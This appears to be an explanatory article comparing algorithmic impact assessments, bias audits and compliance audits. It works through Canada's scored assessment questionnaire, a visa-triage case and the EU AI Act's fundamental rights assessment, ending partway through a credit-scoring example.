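# Algorithmic impact assessments, bias audits and compliance audits: what each can establish about an AI system

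## Three ways of checking an AI system and where they come from

Algorithmic impact assessments, bias audits and compliance audits are the main checks that governments and companies run on computer systems that make or help make decisions about people. Such systems score defendants on their risk of reoffending, flag families to child-welfare offices and sift job applications. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured forecast, normally made before a system is used, of whom the system could affect, how badly, and what its owner will do about it. A bias audit tests a system's inputs or outputs for unequal treatment of defined groups, or unequal results for them. A compliance audit checks whether a system and the organisation behind it meet stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own policy.

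Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads job applicants' CVs, scores each one and ranks the applicants. Recruiters then interview people from the top of the list.

For an impact assessment, the employer's staff would ask what the tool could do to the people it ranks. Someone who spent two years nursing a parent might be ranked lower because of the gap in their CV. A rejected applicant might never learn that software had scored them, and so never complain. Staff can identify these risks before they have a working tool. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), guidance for employers from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), recommends doing the assessment twice, first before buying, on the kind of tool the employer wants, and again before launch, on the tool it bought.

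A bias audit needs data. The auditor runs applications through the tool, or collects scores it has already given, and compares the results for groups such as men and women or older and younger applicants. The guidance includes an invented case very similar to this one. A supplier's audit of a CV-scoring system covers sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and the results suggest that the system may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The employer still buys it, but sends applicants who declare a disability to a human reviewer, and the supplier promises to repeat the audit every six months.

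A compliance audit checks whether the tool and the employer meet rules set beforehand. For example, an auditor might check whether the employer has completed a data protection impact assessment, which UK and EU data protection law requires for high-risk processing of personal data. The auditor might also check whether the employer has planned reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, a duty under section 20 of the UK's Equality Act 2010. A requirement is an audit criterion if it is precise enough for an auditor to judge whether it has been met. An employer could meet many such criteria and still have a tool that scores women too low, if none of the criteria concerned the scores.

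### The parties and the legal terms

The software company here is the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. These terms come from the EU AI Act; British guidance mostly uses "supplier" and "buyer". The distinction matters because neither side holds all the evidence. The provider has the code and the training data, and the deployer knows who applies and what recruiters do with the ranking. In another of DSIT's invented cases, a ranking algorithm performs 20% worse in the employer's pilot than in the tests the supplier showed before the sale, and the supplier suspects that the way the employer labels its data is the cause.

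A provider that tests its own tool is making a first-party check, and an employer that examines the tool as a customer is making a second-party check. A third-party check comes from outside the deal, from an auditing firm, a regulator or a newspaper, although the provider may well be paying the auditing firm. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that more than 524 companies are in the British market for AI assurance, which means producing evidence that AI systems deserve trust. Third-party firms are a fairly small part of that market.

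A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. Race, sex, age, religion and disability are protected in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and some American states add others, such as marital status. A tool can disadvantage a protected group without any record of who belongs to it, because other inputs, called proxies, carry information about the protected characteristic. For example, a home address can be a good predictor of race in a segregated city.

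US law calls intentional discrimination disparate treatment. An employer that set the tool to drop applicants over fifty would be one example. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever anyone intended. The close equivalent in European and UK law is indirect discrimination. Marking applicants down for gaps in employment is a plausible example, since DSIT warns that it can fall disproportionately on parents, carers and people with disabilities or long-term illnesses. The employer may still have a defence if it can justify the practice. Most of the worry about ranking tools concerns disparate impact, because a model that learns from past hiring decisions can reproduce their pattern without anyone meaning to discriminate. Unequal scores can reveal such an effect, but they are much weaker evidence of intent.

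### Origins

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead, and to report the results in an environmental impact statement. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), written for the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, adapts this model to software used by public agencies. An agency would first publish its own definition of an "automated decision system", then disclose each system it had or wanted. It would assess each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities it would affect, and plan how outside researchers could examine it once it was running. After a public comment period, people could challenge an inadequate assessment, or a harmful system that the agency had failed to correct.

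Reisman and colleagues wanted the assessment done before an agency signs a contract, so that the public and elected officials could still object. They wanted it to cover gifts as well as purchases, citing the data-analysis company Palantir, which gave its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, making the city council less likely to notice it. They acknowledged that environmental impact statements, their precedent, had not stopped environmental damage, but said the statements had made agencies more alert to it and kept the public informed. They also criticized European data protection impact assessments for staying private and having no built-in outside review. Many of what are now called algorithmic impact assessments don't meet that standard either. DSIT's definition for employers, for example, covers only the forecast of effects, which the employer can make alone.

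Bias audits descend from field tests for discrimination, which began as activism. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace these tests to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document how often discrimination happened. Civil rights statutes did not yet exist, so the groups relied mainly on persuasion, for which they needed facts. In the 1970s the federal housing department paid for large tests in which people posed as tenants and buyers, and the results influenced federal policy. Researchers later used written applications instead of live testers. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with invented résumés, four to an employer, varying the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those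 with black-sounding names, as Mökander reports in *Auditing of AI* (2023).

A hiring study in which the researcher changes only the applicant's name is an experiment, so any gap in callbacks must come from the name. In many bias audits of software, the auditor instead compares how real applicants from different groups fared. This comparison can show unequal results but not their cause, because the groups may also differ in experience or qualifications. Vecchione and colleagues make this distinction and note that people call both kinds of study "audits". They also describe a limit common to both, the "thin slice", meaning that the study examines only part of a longer process. Of more than 100 hiring studies in one review, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the reviewers found substantial further discrimination after the callback. An audit of a tool that ranks applicants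 would likewise miss what happens in interviews.

Compliance audits have the longest history. Mökander dates the modern form to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required company directors to give investors audited accounts, because shareholders needed a way to hold professional managers responsible. Regulators extended the practice to tax, workplace safety and data protection. Mökander also discusses Michael Power's argument in *The Audit Society* (1997) that financial auditing is largely a "ritual of verification" whose main product is comfort. The word "audit" also covers a separate tradition, in which activist researchers tested landlords and employers to expose discrimination publicly. A company that announces an audit of its AI tool therefore gains some of the credibility of both traditions.

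### The 2020 taxonomy and the UK list

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and DataKind UK, a charity that finds volunteer data scientists for the social sector, argued in *Examining the Black Box* that people were using two terms for four activities. "Algorithm audit" could mean a bias audit or a regulatory inspection. "Algorithmic impact assessment" could mean a risk assessment done before a system goes into use, or an impact evaluation, which measures its effects afterwards.

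A bias audit in this scheme is a narrow test of one hypothesis, usually by outsiders who see only the system's inputs and outputs. The model case is *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found that all three misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women most often. A repeat of the test a year later found that the companies had released new versions, with error rates for that group down by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. This is unusually good evidence that an audit can change a product, but these audits named the companies publicly, and an audit that a vendor keeps private does not create the same pressure.

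A regulatory inspection covers the whole system, including the staff and procedures around it, so the inspector needs either the owner's cooperation or legal powers to compel it. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute found no developed method for regulators to follow.

Most people now use "algorithmic impact assessment" to mean what the taxonomy calls risk assessment, for which its example is the Canadian government's online questionnaire. Its example for impact evaluation is a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016 to score reports of child neglect and abuse. Researchers at Stanford compared outcomes before and after the tool's introduction. They found that staff had become moderately more accurate in choosing which cases to investigate and slightly less accurate in choosing which to leave alone, with no large or consistent differences between racial groups. A forecast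 could not have supplied these findings, because they depended on outcomes observed after the tool was in use. The findings did not end the argument over the tool, since critics feared that the study lent respectability to scoring families at all.

The UK government's list is longer. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, which dates from June 2023, has eight entries. Impact assessment, impact evaluation, bias audit and compliance audit correspond roughly to the four approaches of 2020, with regulatory inspection now a specialised kind of compliance audit. The other four are:

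- certification, in which an independent body attests that a product, organisation or person has met an objective standard;
- conformity assessment, which shows before a product reaches the market that it meets the requirements for it;
- performance testing against numerical benchmarks;
- formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies some requirement.

DSIT also charts when each technique applies. Compliance audits run from a project's scoping to its retirement, and impact assessments from scoping through live operation. Bias audits start only at the development stage, whereas the 2020 taxonomy places them after deployment. Starting at development is still odd, because DSIT's own definition includes bias in the input data, which developers gather two stages earlier.

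### Fixed rules and open questions

*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government unit that later became part of DSIT, had already sorted the techniques differently, into two families. Compliance assurance, which includes compliance audit, certification and formal verification, compares a system with an existing set of standards. Risk assurance, which includes impact assessment, impact evaluation and bias audit, starts from an open question about how the system works and what harm it might do. The assessor then has to judge which risks deserve attention.

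Compliance assurance depends on independent third parties, both to set the standard and to check against it. For risk assurance, in CDEI's view, outsiders can bring expertise but need not be independent, and an employer's own staff may be better placed because they know how the hiring process runs. CDEI saw people confuse the two kinds of assurance. Some wanted impact assessments to prove compliance, which made the assessments long and burdensome, and others expected audits to settle large ethical questions that no checklist covers.

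For the ranking tool, the distinction works well at the extremes. Whether the employer completed a data protection impact assessment is a matter of record, but predicting whether the tool will discourage older people from applying takes judgement, and two careful assessors could disagree. The bias audit is harder to classify because its arithmetic is as exact as anything in a compliance audit, but choosing the groups, the measure and the size of gap that matters takes judgement. CDEI doubted that any single concept of fairness would win complete acceptance, which is a good reason to leave those choices open. But a legislature can settle them by writing the groups and the formula into law, and much of the auditor's task is then to follow the instructions.

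### Why the same words mean different things

None of these schemes has settled the vocabulary. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) observed that people were using "audit" both for examining an organisation against rules and for testing a system with trial inputs, which are "quite different in practice". *Auditing algorithms* (2022), from the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, uses the word more broadly, for any assessment of an algorithmic system, and divides audits by how deep they go. A governance audit examines policies and documents, an empirical audit examines inputs and outputs, and a technical audit examines the code, the data and the method. The paper treats impact assessment and compliance audit as methods of governance audit.

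Conversely, an audit can form part of an impact assessment, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023). By 2023 the institute also counted studies of a system's wider effects on society as audits, whereas in 2020 it had classed them separately as impact evaluation.

| Instrument | Ada Lovelace Institute, 2020 | CDEI, 2021 | Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
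| Algorithmic impact assessment | Risk assessment, a kind of impact assessment | Risk assurance | Governance audit |
| Impact evaluation | Impact evaluation, a kind of impact assessment | Risk assurance | No separate entry |
| Bias audit | Bias audit, a kind of algorithm audit | Risk assurance | Closest to empirical audit |
| Compliance audit | Closest to regulatory inspection, a kind of algorithm audit | Compliance assurance | Governance audit |

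A vendor could therefore truthfully tell an employer that its ranking tool has been audited when the auditor only reviewed policy documents and never tested the tool's scores. Asking for a "bias audit" is only somewhat safer. In New York City's law on automated hiring tools, the phrase means one narrow calculation, which compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how highly it scores them. The calculation does not cover disability, so it would not reveal the fault in DSIT's imaginary CV-scoring system.

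## Carrying out an algorithmic impact assessment: the Canadian method

Canada's federal government prescribes the content of its impact assessment about as strictly as New York City prescribes that of its bias audit. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an online questionnaire for each automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. The answers produce a score that determines how much outside checking and human control the system needs. The European Union's assessments have no such score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes management rules for federal departments, maintains both the directive and the questionnaire. It amended the directive on 24 June 2025 and added more detailed questions to the questionnaire, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on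 AI in government*.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system falls under the directive even if an officer makes the final decision, and that "clients" can include people inside the government. A federal department that bought the CV-ranking tool described earlier would therefore probably have to assess it. The Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data, has a precedent of sorts in the Secretariat's own assessment of a staffing pilot called Knockri.

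### Two rounds, and who takes part

A department completes the questionnaire twice. It does so first at the beginning of the design phase, so that the team knows which safeguards to plan for. It does so again just before the system goes into production and starts to affect people, to confirm that the score still fits the system as built. The department publishes this second version.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official instructions, recommends a team drawn from several disciplines. Lawyers join first, before the department develops or buys anything, to consider whether the program has legal authority for the project and whether a supplier's trade secrets would stop the department from testing the product. The department's privacy office determines whether the system uses personal information and reviews the assessment before publication.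 Diversity specialists help with Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for assessing how a policy's effects differ by sex, age, disability, race and other factors.

IT departments often completed earlier assessments alone. Canadian officials interviewed for the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* said that quality improved once legal and subject experts joined in. They were judging their own process, but the claim is plausible because a programmer may not know how hard it is to reverse an immigration decision.

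### The questions and the score

Sixty-five questions about risk add up to a raw impact score, and 41 questions about safeguards add up to a separate mitigation score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, effects on disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning in use |
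| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, sources |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 | Who took part, at what stage, what concerns they raised |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, ways to appeal, privacy measures |
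| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 | |

The department divides its score by 169 to get a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above 75% is Level IV (very high).

The level depends on more than how badly a system could hurt someone. Data carries slightly more points than impact. A system with the worst possible answer to every question about its impact and about the decision itself would get 60 points from them, or 35.5%, which is only Level II. It would need another 27 points from the other four areas to reach Level III. In practice, a very harmful system would get some of those points, because it would probably use personal data and serve vulnerable people.

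The mitigation score affects the result only if it reaches 80% of its maximum, in which case the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The maximum is 77 and 80% of that is 61.6, so with whole points the department needs at least 62.

Suppose the answers for the CV-ranking tool give a raw score of 96. That is 56.8% of 169, which is Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, it deducts 14.4, leaving 81.6, or 48.3%, and the tool drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points there is no deduction, and the tool stays at Level III.

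The deduction therefore depends only on whether a department reaches 62 mitigation points. A department gets no deduction with 20 points or 61, and the same deduction with 62 points or all 77. The deduction changes the level only for systems slightly above a boundary. For example, a raw score between 51% and roughly 59% falls from Level III to Level II, but a raw score of 65% stays at Level III however many mitigation points the department earns.

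The deduction also does not depend on which risks the safeguards address. De-identifying the data earns points that help to reduce the whole raw score, including the part that comes from irreversible harm to the people affected. A department that scores nothing for consultation can still get the deduction, because the other safeguards are worth 67 of the 77 points, or 87%.

The design has some merit. Sixty-two points represent a good deal of work, and a department just above a boundary has a strong reason to finish that work before launch. The problem is what the department gets in return, which is clear from the requirements at each level.

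### When the answer is unknown

The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it is incautious for the risk questions, where not knowing the answer lowers the assessed risk.

If the supplier of the CV-ranking tool won't disclose where its training data came from, and this and a few similar gaps remove 12 of the 96 points, the raw score falls to 84, or 49.7%. That puts the tool at Level II without any mitigation points. A department that pressed the supplier for answers could end up at Level III.

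The instruction makes some sense in the first round, when the team may not have chosen its data yet and can correct the score later, but much less just before launch. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be better at that stage because it would give departments a reason to find out. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool page contained the same instruction, so the 2025 overhaul left it unchanged.

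### What each level requires

The level determines, among other things, how many outside experts must review the system and whether a person must make the final decision.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | As for Level I |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision, with defined points of human involvement along the way |
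| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | As for Level III |

These requirements come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood before June 2025. The draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the same thresholds but added that, at Levels I and II, staff must take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. The approval rules also get stricter at higher levels. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

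In the worked example, the 62nd mitigation point determines whether the directive allows the tool to reject applicants without a person making the final decision. That point could come from a measure unrelated to wrongful rejections.

Peer review is the main protection against a wrong score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to begin by comparing the department's answers with the available evidence. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it, because so much else depends on the impact level. Reviewers should also have access to the model where possible, but they need not reproduce its results.

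The department chooses the reviewer, checks them for conflicts of interest and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict. It can also publish a plain-language summary in place of the full review, which it writes in consultation with the reviewer. These are familiar weaknesses of paid review. A less familiar one is that Level I systems need no peer review, so if a department's mistaken answers put a system at Level I, the person most likely to notice the mistake never reviews it.

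### Publication and compliance

Departments must publish the final results on the Open Government Portal, in English and French, before the system goes into production. Publication meets part of what Reisman and colleagues wanted, but the process has no public comment period.

Federal agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). They have published more since, including one in March 2026 for a virtual assistant that handles public servants' pay cases (*GC HR and Pay*, 2026).

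It is hard to say how many assessments there should be. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the government's first AI register, which lists 409 systems in 42 federal bodies. Many of these probably play no part in decisions about clients and need no assessment. They found that 86% were for internal use, but this doesn't show how many need an assessment, because a system used by government staff, such as one that sorts visa applications, can still affect decisions about clients.

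Systems that predate the 2025 amendments had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by a consultancy that sells help with these assessments. Shortly before the deadline, hundreds of systems still needed an assessment, according to AI Today's one-line summary of a *Hill Times* analysis. That is weak evidence, but even if the true number was a fraction of that, departments had more assessments left to do than the 22 they had published by 2024.

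The Treasury Board can respond to a breach of the directive with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows, but the consultancy Button notes that the directive has no independent enforcement and does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making. In the law journal *Lex Electronica*, Mabkhout writes that Canadian government directives in general lack true binding legal status.

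### The visa triage assessment and its applicants

One of the immigration department's published assessments covers a system that sorts applications for temporary resident visas, the kind that tourists and visiting relatives need. The system ranks applications by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some. Only officers can refuse an application, and they still screen every applicant for admissibility. They don't see the rules the system used. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the assessment and its peer review with what applicants were writing on Reddit.

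The assessment puts the system at Level II. It rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the system only sorts applications, automates only positive decisions and follows immigration law. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer, so a reader learns little about which features the model uses or how it defines complexity. The department reports that it has processes for testing for bias, keeping audit trails and logging overrides, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public.

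The National Research Council, a federal research agency, did the peer review. It identified the model as a decision tree, a branching series of tests that a person can follow, and called the approach "excellent, simple and clear". The Council looked mainly at the modelling and much less at how officers reach decisions.

To get the applicants' side, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration. Software sorted the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the three about this type of visa, which made up about 5% of the posts. One person described a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour layover, declared C$1,500 for the stay and was refused for insufficient funds. Others compared waiting times, and one reported that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for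 the birth and worried that a second refusal would count against them later. Posters also tried to work out whether their nationality or an existing US visa mattered. The assessment refers to bias testing by gender but contains little about nationality or wealth.

Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the documents and the applicants' experience. The government can easily interpret the model, but applicants still have to guess at the criteria. Applicants believe that their treatment depends on where they come from, whereas the documents present one uniform procedure. Delays disrupt weddings, jobs and care for relatives, and the researchers think the assessment hardly captures these effects.

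None of this proves that the Level II rating was wrong. The Reddit posts can't show that the triage system caused anyone's refusal or delay. The system doesn't refuse applications, and lawyers had already blamed generic refusals on Chinook, a separate spreadsheet-based tool that condenses applications for officers. The roughly 160 posts are also not a representative sample, as the researchers acknowledge, since they come from people who chose to write about their visa problems. They don't rule out the possibility that triage shortened the average wait.

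The point about delay is still a good one, because a system that speeds up routine applications could leave complicated ones waiting as long as before, or longer, and these may come disproportionately from certain countries. The immigration department presumably has the records to check whether this is happening.

### Measurable impacts and institutional incentives

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) offers a general explanation for omissions like this. It distinguishes the harm a person experiences, such as giving birth without her parents there, from an impact, which is a measure assessors construct so that an organisation can record the harm and act on it, such as a processing time or a reversibility score. Drawing on a study of impact assessment in other fields, the paper concludes that organisations assessing algorithms are likely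 to settle on measures that make sense internally but are too far from what people experience. It calls for assessors to define impacts as close to the actual harms as possible, with the affected communities taking part. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a related framework for judging assessment processes, lists "impact" and "harms and redress" as separate components.

This critique applies fairly well to the Canadian weights. The 16 questions about data, which a department can mostly answer from its own files, count for more than the 20 questions about effects on people.

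A pilot project in San José, California, illustrates the difference. Companies trained software on street images to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. An engineer would try to detect tents as accurately as any other object, but accurate detection may itself harm the people living in them. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how Data & Society worked with the city's privacy office on an assessment process through which community organisations could respond to the pilot and influence its scope.

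In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that regulators have to rely on developers' good faith, because only the developers know enough about their systems to assess them. But within a company, the assessment passes through people who want to avoid liability and make a profit, and a frank list of foreseeable harms might later help someone sue. Selbst therefore expected companies to find it hard, at least at first, to use assessments for their main purpose of catching and reducing harm early.

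He was writing about private firms, and a government department has no profits to protect. But the department's own staff score the questionnaire, and they have a reason to score low, since a lower result means less work before a launch date.

The usual reply to both critiques is that the process changes design decisions, even if the resulting document is flawed. People who have to answer questions about appeals and audit trails at the design stage are more likely to build them. Selbst himself accepted a version of this reply. He thought the documentation would help later policymakers even if compliance was patchy, and that assessments could gradually make the industry's culture more accountable.

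There is little evidence for the reply. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 university students complete one of three forms, from the Canadian government, the US government and Microsoft. The students worked in teams of three or four, with roles such as product manager, to assess an imaginary video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose version, and the rest assessed one that interviewed job applicants. The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Half of them changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product, and more students proposed specific ways to reduce harm than before.

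This suggests that filling in a form can change what people think about. It doesn't show that they would build anything differently, and there was no comparison group that discussed the product for the same 80 minutes without a form. The students' new concerns also tended to match the questions on their own form, which supports Metcalf and colleagues. Five students who used Microsoft's form began to worry about stereotyping, and nobody else did. Several who used the US form, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about children. If the questions direct attention this strongly, the design discussion is likely to overlook any harm the questionnaire leaves out.

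In the visa case, the peer review recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the immigration department kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain. The department might have made the same choice without the directive, so the case is only limited evidence that the directive influences design.

### Checking the forecast with an impact evaluation

An impact evaluation can show whether the forecast was right, and the team should start preparing for it during the assessment. For each predicted effect, the team can write down what it expects to observe, for which group and by when, and record the situation before launch. For the visa system, the team could restate "little to no impact" as a prediction that waiting times and refusal rates will not rise for applicants from any country.

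Simply comparing the periods before and after launch could mislead, because application numbers or immigration policy might change at the same time. It would be better to introduce the system at some visa offices first and compare them with the rest, or to send a random share of applications through the old process for a few months. A department that switches everything over on one day without recording a baseline will struggle to separate the system's effects from other changes that year.

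The Canadian rules require some elements of an impact evaluation. Departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule and publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system meets the program's objectives. But a triage system whose objective is faster processing could meet it on average while some applicants waited longer. The 2024 draft amendments came closer to an impact evaluation by proposing that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, and correct problems found in these records.

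Departments must also review the questionnaire on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. They choose the interval, although the Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems and for those that affect many people. A system's level changes only when the department completes a new assessment. If an evaluation found that some applicants were waiting longer, the department would have to enter that finding in a new questionnaire before it could affect the level. Even then, the finding might have little effect on the score if the questionnaire has no question about waiting times.

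## Assessing effects on fundamental rights under EU law

EU law mostly sets the topics to assess and leaves the judgement to the organisation that uses the system, whereas Canada's questionnaire fixes both the questions and the points for each answer. Article 27 of the EU AI Act, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems*, requires certain deployers to assess, before first using a high-risk system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. These are chiefly the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination, consumer protection and access to a court. Article 27 has no scoring system, and no result automatically triggers an outside review or requires a human decision-maker.

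### Who must carry out the assessment

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as employment, education, policing, migration and essential services. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess any listed use except those in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. Other private companies must assess only two listed uses: judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

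A city council that buys the CV-ranking tool therefore needs this assessment, but a private employer that buys the same tool doesn't, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list. Applicants could lose a job to a bad ranking in either case, so harm to applicants can't explain the rule. The rule makes more sense as protection for people who depend on a particular institution, since people can try another employer more easily than another welfare office.

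The assessment must cover:

- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it intends to use the system;
- the people and groups whom the system is likely to affect in that setting;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information that the provider must supply;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints.

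The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an assessment that it or the provider has already done. It must update the information if it considers that any of these elements has changed. The deployer itself decides whether the cases are similar and whether anything has changed. Relying on the provider's assessment has a drawback, because the provider of a credit-scoring tool doesn't know who applies for loans at a particular bank.

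The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and send it the results on an official template. A deployer may be exempt from notifying if the authority has allowed the system into use before its conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for the authority's approval, and it sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the project. The deployer does not have to publish the full assessment, but deployers that are public authorities must enter a summary in the EU's database of high-risk systems.

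Some countries may not be ready to receive these notifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several had not yet appointed supervisory authorities in July 2026. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for documents they need. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi and eight other organisations warn that this indirect route could delay access and weaken independent oversight.

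### The timetable after the 2026 Omnibus

Deployers were due to start these assessments on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 27 covers only the listed uses, so deployers are now due to start these assessments on 2 December 2027.

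Many systems will be exempt, because the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of exempt systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

Suppose a bank installs a credit-scoring tool in 2028 that the provider first sold in 2026. On a plain reading of the amended text, the bank may never have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, as long as the design stays the same. Much will depend on whether regulators treat retraining the tool on new data as a significant change. EDRi and its partners point out that the exemption also gives providers a reason to get systems onto the market before the deadline. *AI Omnibus* (2026), an article by the European Center for Not-for-Profit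 Law, makes the same point.

### The Commission's draft template

The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act, published a draft of the official template on 16 November 2026, with contributions from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft is a questionnaire that guides deployers through each element listed in Article 27, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. An accompanying notice explains, among other things, which deployers must do the assessment, when, and how their duties relate to the provider's.

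Nobody has to use the draft template, but once it is final, deployers will have to use it to prepare the assessment and to notify the authority. The Commission plans to offer the final version as an online tool. Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems.

ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked for a public consultation on the template and for guidance on how to do the assessment. The consultation is now open. The guidance matters at least as much as the consultation, because Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks of harm but provides no scale for rating their likelihood or severity.

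### Rating each right separately

Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, proposes such a scale in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026). The note sets out a method for researchers applying to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and for the ethics experts who review their projects. The Commission's research directorate commissioned the note, but it carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero's research dates from early 2024 and the note doesn't mention the Omnibus.

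Mantelero also led the group that wrote a similar method for the Catalan data protection authority, whose *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* breaks the ratings down into a series of tables. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The team describes the system, its purpose and the people it could affect.
2. It picks out the fundamental rights at stake. An annex to Mantelero's note has examples for 35 articles of the Charter.
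3. For each right, it rates the probability of harm and the exposure, meaning how many people the harm could reach. A table combines these two ratings into a likelihood.
4. It rates the gravity of the harm and the effort that people would need to overcome or reverse it. A second table combines these into a severity.
5. A third table combines likelihood and severity into an overall rating for that right, which is low, medium, high or very high.
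6. The team chooses measures to reduce each risk and rates it again. The rating that is left is the residual risk.

The team expresses the ratings in words and never averages them across rights, because careful handling of a person's data doesn't compensate them for discrimination.

### A credit-scoring example

Suppose a bank plans to use a tool that scores mortgage applicants. The provider trained it on borrowers with long credit histories in the bank's country, and it lowers the score of anyone without a credit history there. People who have recently moved from abroad get low scores even if they earn well and have always repaid their debts. The tool has no input for nationality, but the missing history acts as a proxy for it.

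For non-discrimination, the bank rates the probability of harm as high because the tool marks down nearly everyone without a local credit history. Exposure is also high because many of the bank's applicants are recent arrivals, so the likelihood is high. Gravity is high because a refusal can stop a family from buying a home. Effort is high because a local credit history takes years to build and the applicant may never learn why the bank refused. Severity is therefore high, and so is the overall rating.

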